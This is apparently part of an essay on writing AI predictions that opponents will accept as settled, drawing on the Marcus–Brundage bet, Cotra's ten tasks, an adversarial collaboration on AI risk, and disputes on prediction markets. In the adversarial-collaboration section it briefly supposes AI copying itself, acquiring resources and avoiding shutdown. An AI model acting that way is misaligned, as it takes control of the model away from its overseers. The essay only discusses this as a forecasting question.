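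Others think the proof matters much more than Marcus does. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky calling it the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week earlier, forecasters still expected it around 2035. Both points are about how fast AI is improving and what might come next, so they can be true even if the proof earns Brundage nothing.

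Binder calls the best AI systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, and counts dozens of solutions in a few months, some by AI and some by people with heavy AI assistance. The judges would need to know which were which. Even a much simpler test can be unclear on this point. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By mid-year its author had decided the forecast was clearly wrong, but then looked more closely and found the result more ambiguous.

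"Approximately zero" is therefore defensible on a strict reading, but a lenient judge could reach a higher number. At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* said that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task, and agreed with Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four tasks that year. By December 2026 a lenient judge could add the proofs, and might also add video games, because GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with one software setup, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The total would then be three tasks, one completed by Claude and another by an OpenAI model. Brundage would still need five more in a little over a year.

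### The five tasks Musk ignored

Four of the ten tasks come from an older offer. In 2022 Musk said AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the $100,000, and others brought the total to $500,000, but Musk never replied. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists five tasks, of which an AI would have to do at least three: understand films, understand novels, work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write bug-free code, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

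The same AI could do well on one list and poorly on the other. If it could handle films, novels and proofs, it would meet the target for 2029 but score only three out of ten in the bet with Brundage. Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage, but they also gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements he had proposed would come before 2030.

Marcus set a harder test in 2024 than in 2022, but the wording of the two mostly clears him of moving the goalposts. In 2022 he and Wadhwa wrote that an AI would have to do at least three of five tasks before anyone could really say that AGI had arrived. In 2024 he and Brundage called eight out of ten "strong evidence" of generality. The first standard is a minimum, and an AI could meet it without providing strong evidence. Both lists came out well before their deadlines, and Brundage accepted the harder one. But if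 an AI does three of the original five by 2029, Marcus should record a win for the side Musk declined to take, regardless of the result on the longer list.

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that he was guessing. His silence is weak evidence of whether he believed it. They conceded that half a million dollars was "chump change" to him, so he had little to gain by winning and risked some embarrassment if he lost. People also turn down bets for good reasons. Alexander declined one that Marcus offered in 2022 because they expected the same result. When few people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's generous terms, a reader wondered whether those who talked about short timelines really believed in them. Barnett instead thought that most people, like him, hadn't looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how easy they were.

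### Credit for being clearly wrong

Barnett worried that losing would destroy his credibility. A reader told him not to worry, because he had "made a bet, which is virtuous". Others think this is too generous, because a precise forecast can mislead as badly as a vague one, and its precision may make it more persuasive.

Both views make sense if the judge assesses clarity and accuracy separately. Barnett and Besiroglu named the milestones, the date and the stakes, so everybody, including Barnett, could see the mistake. They deserve credit for that clarity, but the bet should still count as a miss in their records.

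Credit for clarity should also depend on what people do after they lose. Musk has given many dates, but he tends to replace the old ones without mentioning that they were wrong. When Barnett lost, he paid, listed his errors and explained how his views had changed. People who admire Barnett should give equal credit to an optimist who bets on AGI by a certain year, loses and does the same.

Betting helps because bold forecasters risk losing money, but the test they agree on can still be irrelevant to their disagreement. The loser of the Alexander bet owed $100, and afterwards Alexander and Marcus still disagreed about whether AI understood pictures. Barnett and Besiroglu lost on a list that mostly measured exam performance, although Barnett cared about how quickly AI would transform the world. Marcus and Brundage did agree in advance that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of general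 intelligence, but they didn't agree on what a score of seven would mean.

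## Writing a prediction that both sides will accept as settled

Marcus and Brundage could have said what a seven would mean by adding one sentence to their bet. Most of the work of writing a prediction that opponents will accept as settled consists of adding sentences like that before anyone knows the result:

1. Describe the event so that somebody who knew every fact could answer yes or no.
2. Name the population, the measure, the source and the date.
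3. Give a probability.
4. Name a judge with no stake in the result, and say who decides if people dispute the ruling.
5. Say what happens if the measure breaks, for instance because a source stops publishing.
6. Say what evidence would flip the verdict once the judge has given it.

### Two versions of one sentence

Even someone who knew the history of every line of code in the world couldn't say whether the prediction "AI will write nearly all code" had come true, because the predictor hasn't decided what it means. "Nearly all" could mean 90% or 99%. "Code" might or might not include scripts that people run once and delete, and a line that AI drafted and a person then edited could count either way. Amodei's forecast about "the code" also left open whose code he meant.

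The table shows two ways to finish the sentence. Both versions are invented, though Google and JetBrains have published figures of this kind. Both are due on 31 December 2027. In each, a referee approved by supporters and critics makes the decision, and a second referee hears appeals.

| | One company | The profession |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI generates at least 90% of Google's new code | AI writes at least 90% of professional programmers' code |
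| Measure | Google's own count, as it defined it in April 2026 | The average share that programmers report |
| Source | A public statement by Google | JetBrains' survey |
| Probability | 75% | 5% |
| If the measure breaks | Use Google's last figure from 2027; if there is none, cancel the prediction | Use Sonar's survey; if that has stopped too, cancel the prediction |
| What would flip the verdict | Proof within six months that Google counted lines its engineers had rewritten | Proof within six months that the survey mostly reached AI enthusiasts |

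Google's figure was 75% in April 2026, while JetBrains' was 47%. If both keep rising at a moderate pace, the first prediction will come true and the second will fail. Someone who had predicted only "nearly all code" could then claim to have been right, and a critic could disagree with equally good data. It makes sense to publish both versions, because an investor in Google needs the first and a student choosing a degree needs the second.

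People usually skip the sixth step, but one grader of *Situational Awareness* wrote that the verdict against its claim about open-source AI would go back to "open" if the gap between open and private models passed about 18 months for two generations in a row.

Small details in a question's criteria can change a forecast a lot. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wondered whether an "ai created song" would include a human composition with an AI singer, or a human's song with a few AI-made instrument loops. The reader's estimate ranged from about 80% to 5% depending on the criteria. Someone replied that the criteria were one click away, so the question's author had written them, but at least one forecaster hadn't seen them.

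### Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra, who built the Bio Anchors model, has published a set of predictions worth copying. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In August she scored all ten early, in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

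| Area | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Apparently done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a four-minute story with no glaring visual errors | Very close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
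| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the trashiest on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* | Clearly not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Clearly done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad gave the clearest result. Its organisers chose the problems and the date, and several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42, so nobody had to decide which problem was hardest. The wedding and the text adventure were easy to score because AI was nowhere near doing either. Cotra's standard for the adventure was her own opinion of *Counterfeit Monkey*, which could lead to an argument once an AI gets close.

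The birthday party was harder to judge because nobody seemed to have documented a proper attempt. Cotra had delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, which disagreed about whether an AI had done it. Fable's answer was that one probably had, without anyone publicising it, and Sol's was probably not. Cotra leaned towards Sol but called the result unclear. She had prepared for this in January by saying that friends who understood AI would judge untested tasks, and that the AI could spend about what a person would charge. She hadn't said how much effort someone could put into setting up the AI, and by August she suspected that the result might depend on that.

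The prediction about a mathematics paper turned out to combine two predictions, one about doing the mathematics and one about writing the paper. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She decided that the prediction had been "beaten in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics. She had given the event only a 20% chance, so this reading counts against her and is unlikely to be self-serving.

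The wording of one task also changed. In January the standard for *Slay the Spire 2* was a top player, but the version she quoted in August said a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is an easier standard. AI missed both, so the change didn't affect the result, but if the result had been closer, someone would have had to find out which wording was the real one.

Despite all this, the predictions still work well. Suppose the year had ended in August. A strict judge who accepted only Pokémon and the Olympiad problem would give Cotra a Brier score of 0.22. A lenient judge who also accepted the party, the visual novel and the mathematics paper would give her 0.16, the score she should expect if her probabilities were right. The three disputed tasks, out of ten, change her score by 0.06, and either score is better than she would get by giving every task a 50% chance. The two main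 scorers of Marcus's 2024 tweet disagreed by much more.

### Opponents who choose the test together

Cotra chose her tasks alone, whereas in an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on a test that both accept as fair. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this for one of the largest disagreements about AI. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 experts who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

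The main question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covers human extinction and collapses in which, for example, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Somebody who knew every fact could answer the question, but no judge will be around to do so. The participants therefore looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100.

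| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% |

Even the five-point drop was partly due to outside events. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the attention that AI risk had started to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%.

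An example in the report helps explain why the answer to a good question can change a forecast so little. Someone who starts at 25% would drop to 6.2% if a certain event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The event has a 20% chance, so these numbers are consistent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). There is therefore an 80% chance that this person would move by less than five points after learning the answer.

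The groups hadn't simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, and the worried group expected this around 2045. A question that resolves in 2030 can't do much to settle that. (The organisers picked people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't show how far apart experts usually are.)

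Academics who have tried adversarial collaboration mostly like it. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects. Twenty-seven would do it again, though nine of those had reservations, and most rated the results above their usual work. About 34% said somebody had changed their beliefs. Nobody said the evidence had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough.

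The survey reached only people who had finished or nearly finished a project, and those who gave up might have been more critical. Still, several of the scholars valued having to agree on the methods before seeing any data. So the approach seems better at preventing arguments about whether a test was fair than at persuading anyone.

### What markets and tournaments remember

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets also rely on written rules, and they keep a record of what people believed. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that in its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Because the forecasts were recorded, readers can check any later claim that everybody saw this coming. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025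 AI progress?* draws on a similar record from 421 people.

In a prediction market, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) collects the questions, rules and outcomes of 2.37 million markets on one site, Polymarket, along with 1.24 billion trades. Historians of AI could use this data to see what traders thought on almost any day.

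A forecast's number is useful only alongside the exact question. In a report on LEAP, its panel of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute presented 23% as the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panel had estimated something else: what share of its own members would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario best matched reality. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

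### How people dispute a written rule

On Polymarket, somebody proposes an outcome once an event is over, and it stands unless another user challenges it. If people keep disagreeing, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on the outcome. Kalshi, a rival site, has its own staff check outcomes and sends ambiguous cases to a committee. Users dispute about 1.5% of proposals under the UMA system, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

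That is a low rate, but many of the questions are about things like sports results, and some of the disputes were huge:

- Traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The voters decided that this wasn't a suit, as Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, recount, and many traders were furious.
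- A $345 million market on peace with Iran got stuck in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. The rules required a "permanent" peace, and the two sides had signed an interim agreement.
- Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes the argument over whether Cardi B "performed" at the Super Bowl by dancing and mouthing lyrics during somebody else's show. Kalshi's market on the performers had attracted $47.3 million.
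- Two players won the 2024 world championship in blitz chess, but Polymarket's system could accept only one winner, as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes.

All four questions had written rules, but three went wrong because of one ordinary word. Before publishing a prediction, an author could ask an opponent to invent the borderline case that would be hardest to judge.

Questions about AI have the same weaknesses. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* originally had "by 2025" in its title, which some people would take to mean before 2025 began. Its author changed this to "by the end of 2025" a year before AI won gold. Without the change, the two readings would have given opposite answers. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left the decision to unnamed "industry experts", and one reader refused to bet because they considered such experts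 biased.

The source chosen to settle a prediction can matter as much as the wording. After Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute withheld its $1 million prize. Its rules require mathematicians to understand a proof and broadly accept it, and a computer check alone isn't enough, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). A prediction that AI will help win the prize is therefore still open, even though a prediction that AI will help prove the hypothesis has come true.

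Judges can also have a stake in the result. Barron's (2026) examined 50 Polymarket disputes that UMA holders settled by vote. In 36 of them, some voters had bets on the same market, and all of those voters sided with their own bets. This doesn't prove that money changed their votes, since people bet on what they believe. But people who lost bets in those markets couldn't be expected to accept the ruling as fair, which is a good reason to choose judges with no money on the outcome.

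### Measures that break

Even a clear question with an honest judge can fail if its measure stops working. *AI 2027* made a forecast about SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a benchmark wrongly rejected every correct answer to 6% of its problems, a perfect system would score 94%, and a prediction of 95% would fail however good AI became. Memorised answers cause the opposite error, because a model can reach the predicted score without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

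One of Cotra's own measures stopped giving precise results within weeks. In January she predicted that by December the best AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do this for tasks of about 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Her forecast looked far too low, but the test could no longer measure by how much, because METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and the model had solved 14 of them at least once.

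A wrong starting figure can cause a similar problem. Cotra predicted that the yearly revenue rate of the leading AI companies would reach about $17 billion by December 2025, and the organisers of the survey put the real figure at $30.5 billion. She had multiplied their 2024 figure of $4.5 billion by the growth she expected. A friend of hers later thought the 2024 figure should have been $6.4 billion. With that figure, the same growth would have given about $24 billion, still too low but much closer.

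The remedy is to name the replacement in advance and specify when it will be used. Cotra said that if developers had trained an AI on *Slay the Spire 2*, she would instead use a similarly complicated game released later. The rules for Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* cover more cases. They name a leaderboard, specify what happens if the site is down or disappears, and break any remaining tie by alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI.

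Alphabetical order will settle the bet, but it doesn't show which company has better AI. The rules of a related market, Accrue's *Will Company I have the #3 AI model*, specify the leaderboard's scores with "style control" on, a setting that adjusts for things like the length of answers. The order can change with the setting off, so two markets with nearly the same title could have different winners.

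### Why people stay vague

Precise questions tend to cover what is easy to measure. Cotra admits that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this also makes them easier for AI than most work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests that the big betting sites may not have the right questions, and lists some that people actually argue about, such as whether scaling will get all the way to AGI and whether AI will be misaligned. It is hard to write a contract on either question that both sides would sign. A forecaster can instead publish several narrow questions and say how much each answer would change their mind, though the experience of the 22 participants suggests that it may not change much.

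Commentators also have a good reason to keep their forecasts vague, as long as readers punish precise misses and forget vague ones. A columnist who writes that AI is heading for trouble can claim credit for almost any bad news. If the columnist instead gives a 70% chance that a named company's revenue will fall by June, critics can quote the forecast in July if it doesn't. People can quote Cotra's admission that she "completely bombed" the revenue question only because she gave a number. Readers could change this incentive by giving very little weight to predictions with no date or number, even ones they agree with.

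### Which of these methods work

Evidence supports some of this advice. Kent's colleagues had very different odds in mind for "serious possibility", so replacing such phrases with numbers removes one source of argument. Recording forecasts when people make them prevents the memory errors that Fischhoff and Beyth found.

The evidence that careful wording prevents disputes is weaker than expected. Wen and colleagues gave AI models the rules of 549 disputed Polymarket markets and 549 undisputed ones, without the outcomes. The best model told them apart 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes come mainly from messy events, such as conflicting news reports, rather than badly written rules. But all of these markets had written rules, so the study can't show how they compare with a tweet that has none. The models may also have missed flaws that a trader with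 money at stake would find.

There is some evidence that judges are more accurate when they reach their verdicts independently than when they discuss them first. Kota had three AI models resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions. When the models voted separately, with more weight for confident answers, they were right 83% of the time. When they debated first, this fell to about 76%, because confident models talked others out of correct answers. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 98% of the time. People may behave differently, but the panel in Marcus and Brundage's bet could easily write down their verdicts before they talk.

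AI judges might also be useful for a first ruling. In Wen and colleagues' study, the best model matched the final decision in 90% of 259 disputes. But this measures agreement with the people who voted on the disputes, some of whom had bets.

Hiding the author's name from graders is a plausible but untested idea. One arbiter in the survey by Isch and colleagues hid the experimental conditions from herself until she had analysed the data and written up the results. A grader of predictions could do something similar by having an assistant remove the names. This should reduce the effect of loyalty to particular people, but a grader who dislikes AI companies can still tell an optimistic prediction from a sceptical one, and will probably recognise Hinton's remark about radiologists even without his name. A simple test would be to give 100 people the same 50 obscure predictions, show the authors'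 names to only half of the people, and compare the two groups' scores.
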